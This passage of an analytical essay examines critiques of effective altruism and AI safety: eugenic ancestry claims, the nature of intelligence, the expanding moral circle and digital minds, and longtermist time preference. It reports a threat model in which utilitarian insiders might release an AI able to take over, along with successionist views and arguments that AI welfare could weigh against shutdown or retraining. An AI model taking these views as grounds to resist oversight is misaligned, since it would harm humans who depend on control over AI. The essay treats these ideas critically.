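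David Thorstad, a philosopher formerly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has examined this tolerance in a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism, about "human biodiversity", a term for the idea that races differ genetically in socially important traits such as intelligence. Thorstad regards it as race science under a more respectable name. He cites Manifest and rationalist writing to argue that communities close to effective altruism have been far too willing to give the idea a hearing.

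Hereditarian views about intelligence and race have also appeared on the movement's own forum. In 2024 a pseudonymous contributor to the EA Forum wrote about the subject, frequently citing Richard Lynn, who described himself as a "scientific racist" and in 1994 spoke of "phasing out" the peoples of "incompetent cultures". Another member responded by setting out Lynn's record. Transformer notes that LessWrong hosts posts about "techno-eugenics". An open forum will always attract some posts that most of its readers reject, so their responses are better evidence of the movement's views than the posts themselves. Some members clearly hold hereditarian views, but nobody seems to have published a figure for how many. One anonymous question in the EA Survey would tell us more than another collection of quotations.

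### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Gebru and Torres don't depend on a headcount, because their argument is about where the goal of building artificial general intelligence came from. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres starts from Bostrom's email and traces longtermism back to the eugenics of the last century. The fuller argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century ranked people by their supposed inherited worth, relied heavily on intelligence tests, and tried to control who had children.
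2. Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.
3. Later in the century, new technology made it possible to imagine altering people directly. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises this as the move from first-wave to second-wave eugenics.
4. Transhumanists then helped to make artificial general intelligence a goal, and many of them hoped for a mind superior to any human one.
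5. The pursuit of such a mind therefore continues the eugenic project. Racism, ableism and other prejudices of the early eugenicists survive in it, according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society.

Good evidence supports some of the historical links. Globaia notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and lower humanity's average ability. But Bostrom didn't treat this as urgent. He pointed out that IQ scores had been rising for decades, and expected genetic engineering to arrive long before such a slow process could matter.

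Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looks for traces of this history in current research. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers by subject, drawn from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 about AI safety, only eight mentioned race and none made it central. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety issue. Silva attributes this to the field's roots, which lead it to treat anti-Black racism as outside the scope of catastrophe.

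The counts partly follow from Silva's definitions. Each paper could have only one main subject, and discrimination came under "ethics", while "safety" covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore normally count as ethics. Silva has better evidence from AI companies' safety frameworks, which mostly don't set a level of discrimination that would require the company to act, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. This shows that the field has a narrow idea of harm, but not that eugenics is the reason. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone has grounds for studying that first, whatever they think about race.

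The standard reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in algorithms. Brennan points out that effective altruists can worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes a related distinction between the general concept of AI safety and particular conceptions of it. Gebru and Torres's objections apply to a conception in which artificial general intelligence has a special and desirable place in human history. Someone could reject that conception and still want to stop AI systems from causing disasters.

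### How much can intelligence do?

Ancestry gives us a reason to look for assumptions that people have inherited without examining. The most likely one here is that intelligence is a single quantity, and that more of it brings more power over almost everything. The statistician I. J. Good relied on something like this in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

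*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) disputes the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. Psychologists infer general intelligence, or *g*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But factor analysis, the statistical method they use, can't rule out other explanations for this pattern, and critics object that psychologists can only validate intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. AI researchers who look for an equivalent of *g* in machines face the same objections. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on one scale, because a machine might be outstanding at many things and still fail at something obvious. A high score on an IQ test therefore wouldn't show that the machine was capable in general.

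Even a very intelligent machine might achieve less than its admirers expect, because factors other than intelligence often limit progress. A new drug, for example, needs clinical trials however clever its designer is. Cremer described the attitude she met among effective altruists as "solve intelligence, solve everything else", which is plainly too strong as a general rule.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) doubts that general intelligence is worth having. It argues that every major ability intelligence provides also makes some catastrophe possible, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that artificial minds would have the same problem. Although this is a criticism of people who admire intelligence, it is close to what AI safety researchers fear. Yudkowsky long ago stopped assuming that smarter minds would be more moral. He has also complained that people picture intelligence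 as running from the village idiot to Einstein, when the two would be almost side by side on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. His scale still ranks minds along a single line, but it shrinks the differences between people, which eugenicists exaggerated.

The progress of AI since theorists of superintelligence wrote is the strongest evidence that they were not simply exaggerating. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which defended the theory, admitted that no AI could then pass a reading comprehension test for six-year-olds. Ten years later, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still get some questions wrong that most people find easy, especially about images, which is what we would expect if intelligence isn't a single quantity. But a machine doesn't need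 to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. One that could break into computers, deceive people and carry out long plans might do enormous harm even if it often misread clocks. People can therefore make the case for worrying about AI without relying on *g*, as long as they make it ability by ability.

It is less clear how far this success will extend beyond mathematics and software, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and engineers have to build things and see whether they break. AI research, the important case for Good's argument, is somewhere in between. Much of the work is programming, but testing an idea about how to train a large model can tie up thousands of chips for weeks.

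## The expanding moral circle, from distant strangers to digital minds

Effective altruists tend to care about creatures with hardly any intelligence, even though their movement prizes it. They pay for improvements in the lives of farmed shrimp, argue about whether ants feel pain, and have started to ask what people might owe to AI systems. Most of them follow Peter Singer in thinking that a being's interests count if it can suffer, however unintelligent it is. Some critics find this cold towards people closer to home. Others now fear that it could lead to AI systems replacing humanity.

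### Singer's argument

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, set out to explain why human altruism reaches so far beyond the relatives and allies whom evolution would lead us to help. His answer has six steps:

1. Altruism began as an evolved tendency to help relatives, members of one's own group and people likely to return the favour.
2. People who live together and can talk have to justify their conduct to one another. "It's good for me" gives nobody else a reason, so a justification can't rest on the speaker's own position.
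3. Anyone who accepts this has accepted that their interests count for no more, ethically, than the similar interests of others in the group.
4. The same reasoning applies to the group itself. It is one group among many, and "they are ours" is no better a reason than "it's mine".
5. It applies to our species too, because animals also have interests. It stops only at things that can't feel, such as rocks, because nothing we do matters to them.
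6. So people who reason consistently will give equal weight to the similar interests of every being that can suffer or enjoy its life.

Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which may take you further than you meant to go when you stepped on.

The weak point in the argument is the move from the second step to the third. A rule can avoid favouring the speaker and still allow favouritism. "All parents should put their own children first" gives one parent no advantage over another, and any parent can defend it to the rest. Singer accepts many rules like this, but only because children do better when their parents put them first. His critics think parents don't need that justification, and the bare idea of justifying yourself to others doesn't show that the critics are wrong. The argument works better against people whose only reason for ignoring a victim is that the victim belongs to another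 group.

Singer also believed that reason really has widened the circle over time. Some psychologists say something similar about childhood, but Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, collected evidence that points the other way. In one study, children aged five to ten heard stories about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and said whether a bystander had to help. The youngest said yes whether the bystander was a parent, a friend or a stranger. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents had to. In India and Japan, older children generally went on including friends and strangers, and in Uganda they did so even more than the younger ones. Culture therefore seems to matter at least as much as growing powers of reasoning. (Other experiments have found that children share more with strangers as they get older,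 so the question is still open.)

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, also doubts that history shows a simple expansion of the moral circle. Ancient societies believed they had duties to gods, spirits, sacred places and the dead. Modern people have dropped nearly all of these duties, and call only the additions to the circle progress. A defender of Singer can reply that people stopped sacrificing to gods because they stopped believing in them, so they changed their minds about what exists rather than about who matters. Gwern thinks this reply is too easy, because it would let people discount every exclusion in the same way. The reply works for gods, but less well for ancestors, because nobody doubts that they existed. The same dispute is likely to arise over AI, because people who exclude AI systems from the circle will say that these systems have no minds.

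Singer's claim about what we ought to do would stand even if the moral circle had shrunk over time. But the evidence weakens the idea that anyone who disagrees with him is just behind the times.

### Four separate commitments

Critics often treat a wide moral circle as a single belief. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, is one example. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, runs together effective altruists' doubts about putting one country first, putting one species first, and putting our own children ahead of later generations. There are at least four commitments to consider, and a person can hold the first without the others:

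- Scope is about which beings count at all. Many philosophers, including Singer, draw the line at sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that others think any kind of consciousness is enough, or even some kinds of desire or agency.
- Weight is about how much each being counts. Singer gives equal weight to similar interests, but that doesn't put an ant on a level with a child, since whatever an ant feels is presumably much less.
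- Summing is about whether the small interests of many beings can together outweigh a large interest of a few.
- Replacement is about whether some beings may disappear so that happier or more numerous ones can take their place.

Nearly everyone agrees that a distant child and a neighbour both count morally, so the argument is about how much weight each deserves. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, saving a life costs about 180 times less in the world's poorest countries than in the United States or Britain. Someone who adds up lives would therefore have to value one neighbour above 180 distant children to justify spending the money at home. Few defenders of family and community value neighbours nearly that highly, so most could accept much of EA's advice about charity while rejecting Singer's philosophy.

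It is uncertain whether ants belong in the moral circle at all. The 2024 EA Survey asked about the chance that ants have good or bad experiences, such as pain. The average respondent somewhat agreed that it is above 10% and was neutral on whether it is above 50%. Suppose it is exactly 10%, and that an ant's pain, if it exists, matters a ten-thousandth as much as a person's. A colony of 100,000 ants would then count for as much as one person, since 0.1 × 0.0001 × 100,000 = 1. The ten-thousandth is made up, and nobody knows the true figure, but the example shows how much the result depends on adding up the ants' interests. Believing that ants matter is enough to give us a reason not to pour boiling water on a nest for fun, but we could weigh the nest against a person only if we also added up those interests.

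A trillion digital minds would raise all four questions. We would have to know whether software can feel anything, how strong its feelings are, and whether a thousand copies of one program count a thousand times. If the minds already existed, someone who concluded that they have strong feelings and that every copy counts would have to share the world with them. Choosing to create them and let humanity dwindle to make room would also require believing that new happy beings can make up for the loss of existing people, which someone could donate to shrimp charities all their life without believing.

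### Friends, family and species

Graham (2017) suggests that most people probably feel both that we should care more for those close to us and that we should extend our concern as far as we can. People differ in how they resolve this conflict. An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, offers two defenses of caring more for what is near.

The first is practical. Our concern for nearby problems carries information that distant planners lack, just as market prices reflect what thousands of scattered people know. A volunteer at the local food bank can see who is hungry and what would help. Effective altruists can accept this argument and test it. GiveWell estimates that $5,500 spent on mosquito nets saves a life, and a donor in Boston may know her own street very well and still find no way to do as much good there with the same money. If local knowledge is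 so valuable, that is also a reason to give cash to poor people abroad, who are closer to their own problems than any donor.

The second defence is that what we owe a friend comes from the friendship itself, and we can't work it out by asking what anyone in her position deserves. An impartial thinker can reply that the world is happier with friendships in it. But as the philosopher Michael Stocker pointed out in 1976, a patient would be disappointed to learn that a friend had visited the hospital only because it was the right thing to do.

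In practice the movement mostly avoids the problem. The Giving What We Can pledge leaves members nine-tenths of their income for family, friends and holidays. The New Atlantis objects that nothing in the theory justifies stopping there, so moderate members have to rely on other moral traditions to justify their moderation. The objection is right, but this gap in the theory is a fault only if effective altruism has to be a complete morality, which many members have never wanted.

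The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a larger loyalty, to the human species, in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Singer calls this loyalty "speciesism", by analogy with racism. Williams replied that "it's a human being" is already a reason for us to help, and that we don't need to show that humans rank first from a neutral standpoint, because he thought no such standpoint exists. He imagined wise and kindly aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought the only thing left to ask any humans who came to agree with them was which side they were on.

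Singer answered that people ask the same question in ethnic conflicts, to make doubters look like traitors. Williams had tried to answer this objection in advance by observing that racists rarely give skin colour itself as their reason. They usually claim some defect, such as low intelligence, whereas "human" seems to need no such support. People do talk about the two differently, but that may not show that loyalty to humans is justified and loyalty to a race isn't. Williams also thought we should care about the suffering of animals, so his argument allows for wide moral concern and mainly counts against replacing humans.

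A cruder complaint is that people who love humanity neglect the humans around them. Charles Dickens called this "telescopic philanthropy" in *Bleak House*. His Mrs Jellyby is so busy with a settlement scheme in Africa that she doesn't notice her own children are dirty and falling down the stairs. The scheme fails because the local king wants to sell the settlers for rum, and an effective altruist would criticise her for that failure too.

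The complaint returned to politics in January 2025, when the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. He accused the far left of inverting this order, and cited the Christian idea of *ordo amoris*, the order of love. Pope Francis replied in a letter to American bishops about the deportation of migrants. He denied that Christian love spreads outwards step by step, and pointed to the Good Samaritan, who stops for a stranger. Christian tradition offers some support for both positions. Thomas Aquinas held that we owe more to those closest to us, but also that a stranger in extreme need can come before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent, which leaves room for donating to fight malaria abroad.

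### The heat maps

People who believe that the left has inverted the order of love often share a pair of heat maps. The map for conservatives is bright towards the centre, near family and friends, while the map for liberals is bright further out, towards animals, plants and even rocks. According to *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), the US Department of Homeland Security has used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

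The maps come from Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*. In one of their seven studies, 131 Americans did two tasks using a diagram of 16 rings that ran from immediate family to "all things in existence". In one task, they divided 100 "moral units" among the rings. They were told that the categories didn't overlap, so units given to extended family did not also go to immediate family. In the other task, they clicked on the ring that showed how far their moral circle extended. The heat maps show these clicks. A click on "all living things" meant that the person's concern reached that far and still included their family. The caption could confuse readers because it describes the maps as "indicating highest moral allocation". *moral circles* (2024), a blog post about the study, distinguishes between the two tasks.

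Conservatives gave a larger share of their moral units to humans (a correlation of 0.32), but the total was fixed, so every unit a liberal gave to animals was one fewer for people. When Waytz and colleagues let 263 other people hand out as many units as they liked, the correlation fell to 0.14, and ideology no longer had any clear relation to the number of units given to humans. But the totals ranged from 10 to 10^53, so a "moral unit" can't have meant the same thing to everyone. In a separate study of 3,364 people, conservatives reported slightly more love for their families, but ideology accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation.

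Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues, including one of the 2019 study's researchers, tested the claim of inversion in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They had people rate each kind of being separately, so someone could put both their mother and a coral reef in the innermost circle. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and among several thousand people online, both liberals and conservatives gave the highest ratings to those closest to them. People who cared more about distant beings did not care less about close ones. When 899 people had to divide 100 points, liberals gave slightly fewer to family and friends than conservatives did, but still put them first.

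Effective altruists could be an exception. Most lean left and they score high on compassion, but these studies did not separately examine people who had been persuaded by argument to treat strangers as equals. Adding Law's rating scale to the next EA Survey would show whether such people still put their families first.

### Beneficiaries who can't answer back

The philosopher Alice Crary is more concerned with who directs help than with how far it reaches. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) argues that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong, and that effective altruism relies on the assumptions of standard economics. She and other critics have also complained that the people and animals who receive help have no say in what donors do for them.

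In 2019, GiveWell paid for a survey that asked about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya how they would weigh saving lives against raising incomes, and it used the results in its calculations. This was more than most charities do, but the people surveyed could not overrule GiveWell if they disliked its conclusions.

Crary's complaint gets stronger as the moral circle widens. Villagers can object to a badly designed programme, but shrimp and digital minds that nobody has built yet can't, so people who claim to speak for them are hard to contradict. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who wants power on behalf of such beings, but it doesn't justify ignoring them, since babies can't speak for themselves either.

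Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the moral circle is too small in practice and increasingly includes only other effective altruists. It mentions that Manifund, which raises money for EA projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former deputy. Much of the movement's spending on training and community-building does go to its own members, but the charge is hard to reconcile with how much Coefficient Giving now gives to GiveWell's programmes.

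### Happy AIs and human extinction

The worry about wide circles reaches its limit in the work of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. An entry in the movement's own criticism contest, *The Happiness Maximizer*, had already argued that EA is an existential risk. Hendrycks makes a more specific case in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026):

1. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it.
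2. AI systems may come to feel pleasure and pain. They might get more pleasure from each watt of power than people do, and there could be far more of them.
3. The sum would then be largest if AIs got almost everything, even if that left people with nothing.
4. Many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way.
5. Nobody can steer the future precisely. If these people ever have to choose between securing humanity's survival and keeping open the chance of a universe full of happy AIs, some may gamble with humanity.

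Hendrycks gives the example of a public vote to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought human control would deprive future AIs of too much happiness might release an AI that could take over. He therefore calls their influence an "insider threat" and wants the government to block it once AI systems can do most AI research.

The third step is a version of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more pleasure from resources than we do that utilitarians would have to give it all of them. Hendrycks quotes a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. He takes this as a sign that utilitarians would choose the super-beneficiaries over humans if they couldn't have both. But the compromise might not be a bad deal for humans,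 since 0.01% of a galaxy like ours would be roughly ten million stars.

Hendrycks is right that a strict total utilitarian who accepted the second step would have to prefer the AIs, at least in principle. A member of the EA Forum shared the article in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* as a rare fair portrait of the movement. One reader there objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality only because he dislikes where it leads. Slave owners would have disliked where it led too. But the case against slavery needs only the claim that enslaved people's interests weigh as much as anyone else's, not the claim that happier beings may replace existing ones. Someone can be impartial among everyone who exists, or ever will, and still deny that we have a duty to create happy beings, let alone by sacrificing people's lives.

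Hendrycks misses the same distinction. He recommends Eigenism, a theory that weights each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the person deciding. This protects humanity, but it changes how much every being counts, when rejecting the replacement of humanity would be enough. Another reader found that, by Eigenism's own figures, the family dog counts about 75% as much as all strangers from other cultures combined.

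His evidence about who believes in replacement is much weaker than his logic. He mentions that the Amodeis have connections to Holden Karnofsky and that Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was once married to William MacAskill. These ties don't show what any of them think about the pleasures of machines. He also cites a guess by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior. That figure isn't from a survey, and a person could hold the view without being a utilitarian.

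Hendrycks has better evidence from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Matthew Adelstein, who has worked there, argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, a senior researcher, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, although Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a lone dictator, not a democracy. These two writers show that people close to EA discuss the idea seriously, though not that the movement as a whole supports it.

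Two months later, Connor Williams extended the charge to effective altruism as a whole in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams calls the movement "too open to handing the future to AI" and too close to AI companies, and wants humanists to take the lead. Handing the future to AI could mean letting AI systems make the important decisions while people live comfortably under them. Many people would hate that, and it might well end in disaster, but a person could support it without wanting humanity to die out.

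Survey evidence suggests that most effective altruists do not hold the more extreme view. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey leaned, on average, against the idea that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. Their answers peaked at "strongly disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree". Agreement had risen since 2022, but only by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

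Hendrycks could answer that he is worried about a few powerful people, not the average member. Respondents who agreed about digital minds tended to give AI risk a higher priority, so the belief may be more common among those who work on AI. But even they might be horrified by machines replacing humanity, since someone can expect most future happiness to belong to machines and still insist that humans survive alongside them. To test Hendrycks's fourth step, a researcher would have to ask employees of AI companies, anonymously, whether happier machines would make up for the loss of humanity, and nobody seems to have published such a survey.

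### AI welfare and successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity. Its best-known supporters are not effective altruists. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense" (Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that "we should not resist succession". Guillaume Verdon, who helped start the accelerationist movement, wants more intelligence in the universe and thinks that clinging to the human form gets in the way. AI professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry see replacement as the next step in evolution (openparliament.ca).

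These people mostly appeal to intelligence or evolution, and they could in theory welcome successors that felt nothing. Any utilitarian would regard that outcome as a catastrophe, including one who hoped for happy successors. One forum reader pointed out that a utilitarian with that hope would still need to solve alignment first, because there is no particular reason to expect a misaligned AI to create happiness.

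Research on AI welfare makes a more modest claim. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) starts from uncertainty about whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests. It calls for better ways to assess them and for companies to prepare policies for treating them with an appropriate level of moral concern, which may turn out to be zero for some systems. MacAskill has since urged effective altruists to work on AI welfare and other neglected problems in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*.

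In Jacobsen's *Jeff Sebo on Ethics, Sentience, and the Future of Moral Consideration*, Sebo, one of the philosophers behind this work, rejects what he calls human exceptionalism, the assumption that humans always matter most and should always take priority. Someone who rejects this assumption accepts that humans will sometimes come second, but need not want humanity to end. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sebo said that AI systems might have both rights and duties. When the interviewer raised the right to bear arms, he said we might want to revisit the Second Amendment before giving AI systems weapons.

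Concern for AI welfare can be a reason to build fewer AI systems. If they can suffer, making billions of them and putting them to work could be a moral disaster, and the safest course would be to wait until we understand them better.

AI welfare can still conflict with AI safety. Safety researchers test AI systems under pressure, monitor them, retrain them and shut them down. If the systems have interests, some of this might wrong them, and if they had legal rights, it might be unlawful. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that legal personhood for today's most advanced AI would be unjustified and disastrous. Hoel and Aguirre think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the right kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems work more like swarms than individuals.

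Not everyone in AI safety wants to widen the moral circle. Anthony Aguirre, who doesn't, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The work doesn't require it either, since an alignment researcher who fears for her own children has reason enough to do her job, whatever she thinks about ants or digital minds. She could still agree with the strongest believers in AI welfare on at least one precaution, which is to avoid building AI systems that might be conscious until we know what we would owe them.

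## Time preference: patience, longtermism and urgency

Moral concern can extend to people distant in time as well as in space, and people not yet born may vastly outnumber those alive today. Critics say that effective altruists and AI safety researchers have unusual time preferences. "Time preference" can mean at least three things, and a person can be unusual in one sense but ordinary in the others.

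### Three meanings of "time preference"

One is patience about your own rewards. Cheung (2024), in *Time preference*, notes that economists call this subject intertemporal choice and psychologists call it delay discounting. Psychologists often use this formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is a reward, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. The number k measures impatience. For someone with a k of 0.01, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.3, or about $77, so they would rather have $80 today. Someone with a k of 0.0005 values the same promise at about $98.50, so they would wait.

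Another meaning concerns how a society should weigh benefits that arrive in different years. Economists usually start from a rule named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate r has two parts, δ and ηg. The first, δ, is pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. The second, ηg, accounts for people getting richer, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as consumption rises. If our descendants are richer than we are, a dollar will do less for them than for us, so we can discount it and still count their lives equally with ours.

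Even a small δ has large effects over long periods. At 1% a year, one life today counts as much as about 145 lives in 500 years. Over 2,000 years the figure is about 440 million, so an ancient Roman discounting at this rate would have valued one neighbour's life above the lives of everyone now in the United States. Ramsey thought this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers with no connection to effective altruism agree. It has a few defenders, including the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who has extended the case for putting family first by arguing that we may owe more to nearer generations because they are our closer kin.

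Longtermism is the third thing, and it is a claim about priorities. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The welfare of future people matters as much as ours.
2. There could be far more of them than there are of us.
3. Some of what we do now will have lasting effects on how their lives go, or on whether they live at all.
4. We can tell which actions would help, at least well enough to act.
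5. The expected benefits are large compared with what the same effort would do for people alive today.
6. So improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. (Strong longtermists say it is the most important one.)

Setting δ to zero supports only the first premise. Someone could care about people in the year 3000 as much as she cares about her neighbours and still give all her money to malaria charities, because she has no idea what would help people so far in the future.

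Longtermists who aim to prevent extinction usually need the further premise that it is a great loss if future people never exist. Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that we need to prevent human extinction, but they generally did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. Perhaps the deaths of individual people are so terrible to imagine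 that participants didn't think about the generations that would have followed.

### Patience about money

AE Studio gave effective altruists and alignment researchers part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which offers choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Both groups had very low discount rates, which AE Studio thought made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers". Education and savings could also explain the result, since educated people with savings can easily wait a month for $100 and tend to be patient in such tests. AE Studio did not compare its respondents with people of similar income and schooling.

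AE Studio also found that alignment researchers who discounted the future more steeply were slightly keener on theoretical research, with a correlation of 0.19. It suggested that these researchers feel less urgency about AI and so don't mind work with no immediate use. This explanation is odd, because steep discounting usually indicates impatience. The result may well be due to chance, since a correlation at least this strong would turn up about three times in a hundred if there were no real link, and AE Studio compared many pairs of answers.

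Patience about money is a poor guide to how much someone cares about future generations. In *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) asked 542 people how far they agreed with statements about protecting people 1,000 to 1,000,000 years from now. Those who agreed more also tended to feel closer to their own future selves and to think more about the consequences of their actions, but the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.23, so neither trait accounted for more than about 5% of the variation.

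*Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment* (Law, Amormino and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured patience directly in 5,801 students at 35 universities in 12 countries. ("Social discounting" here means valuing a benefit less when it goes to someone more socially distant from you, and is unrelated to Ramsey's rule.) Students who discounted delays less showed more concern for future generations, but how they treated socially distant people predicted that concern better. Caring about future generations seems to be more like caring about strangers than like being willing to wait for money. If that holds for effective altruists too, critics who list a wide moral circle and unusual time preferences as separate traits are partly counting the same trait twice.

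### How many effective altruists are longtermists?

The 2024 EA Survey asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, a view close to strong longtermism. The average answer was neutral, but the answers formed two separate peaks. Agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point since 2022. Support was lower still among the effective altruists AE Studio surveyed. Only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though they predicted that more than 40% of the community would. The sample left out technical alignment researchers, who might have raised the figure. Critics who treat longtermism as effective altruism's defining belief are therefore describing only part of the movement.

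In the EA Survey, people who endorsed longtermism tended to give AI risk a higher priority, and global health and climate change a lower one. But this doesn't show that most people who worry about AI do so for the sake of the far future. One reader asked why the survey's organisers would treat AI risk as a longtermist cause when so many people expect the danger within ten years. The organisers replied that respondents who rated AI highly also gave the longtermist category almost twice as large a share of resources. That is weak evidence, because the category's label included "global catastrophic risks", so someone afraid of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would naturally have put her concern there. Answers to the direct question about the long-term future are better evidence, and they were moderately associated with the priority given to AI risk.

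Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI safety researchers the same question. AE Studio conceded that its survey couldn't distinguish effective altruists who feared AI for near-term reasons from those who feared it for long-term ones.

### Do longtermists care less about the living?

Psychologists have looked for longtermists among the general public. In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) gave Americans seven statements, such as that we can steer the long-term future onto a better course. They asked how far participants agreed with each statement, from 0 to 100, for four dates up to a million years away. They classed people as longtermists if they averaged at least 75 for the nearest date and scored no lower for the later ones. In earlier research by the same group, 23.5% of Americans had qualified.

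Critics had suggested that longtermists care less about people alive today. In the first new study, of 693 people, longtermists cared slightly more. Their average concern for groups of people whom many exclude from moral concern was 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.53 among the other participants. They also showed more concern for animals and nature. The difference in overall concern reappeared in most of the later studies but not in one of them. Even longtermists showed less concern for people in the distant future than for outsiders living now, contrary to what longtermism recommends.

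This only partly answers the critics, because people can agree with the statements without giving anything up. Someone can express great concern for both a refugee today and a child in the year 12,000, but a charity can spend each dollar on only one of them. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might qualify as longtermists if the questions made them choose. Agreeing with seven statements is also a much smaller commitment than organising a career around them.

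In the first study of *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024), 246 people chose between saving one living person for certain and having some chance of saving ten people in the future. The chance ranged from 0% to 100%, and the ten would live between 100 and 100,000 years from now. Someone who counted all lives equally and wanted to save as many as possible on average would choose the ten whenever the chance was above 10%. Participants demanded better odds the further in the future the ten lived.

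In later experiments, Law and colleagues found that people cared more about the future when help for it seemed more certain. The link did not appear to arise because caring more made help seem more certain. Many people who resist longtermism may therefore doubt the fourth premise, that we know what would help, more than the first. But distance in time still mattered when the stated odds were the same. Either participants valued remote people less or they didn't believe the odds, and it would be reasonable to doubt a stated 60% chance of saving someone in 100,000 years.

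### Sacrificing the present

Émile Torres and Alice Crary both accuse longtermists of sacrificing present people to a speculative future. Torres fears that longtermism could justify atrocities, an alarm caused by arithmetic like Nick Bostrom's. In 2013, Bostrom assumed that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, and calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. If that is right, almost any harm to people living now would seem justified if it reduced the risk even slightly. Crary worries more about neglect, and has argued that longtermism draws attention away from the economic and political arrangements that harm people today.

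Shulman and Thornley (2024) agree with Torres on the logic, even though they want governments to do much more against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, they say that a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it also implies that we should reduce existential risk at extreme cost to the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on it.

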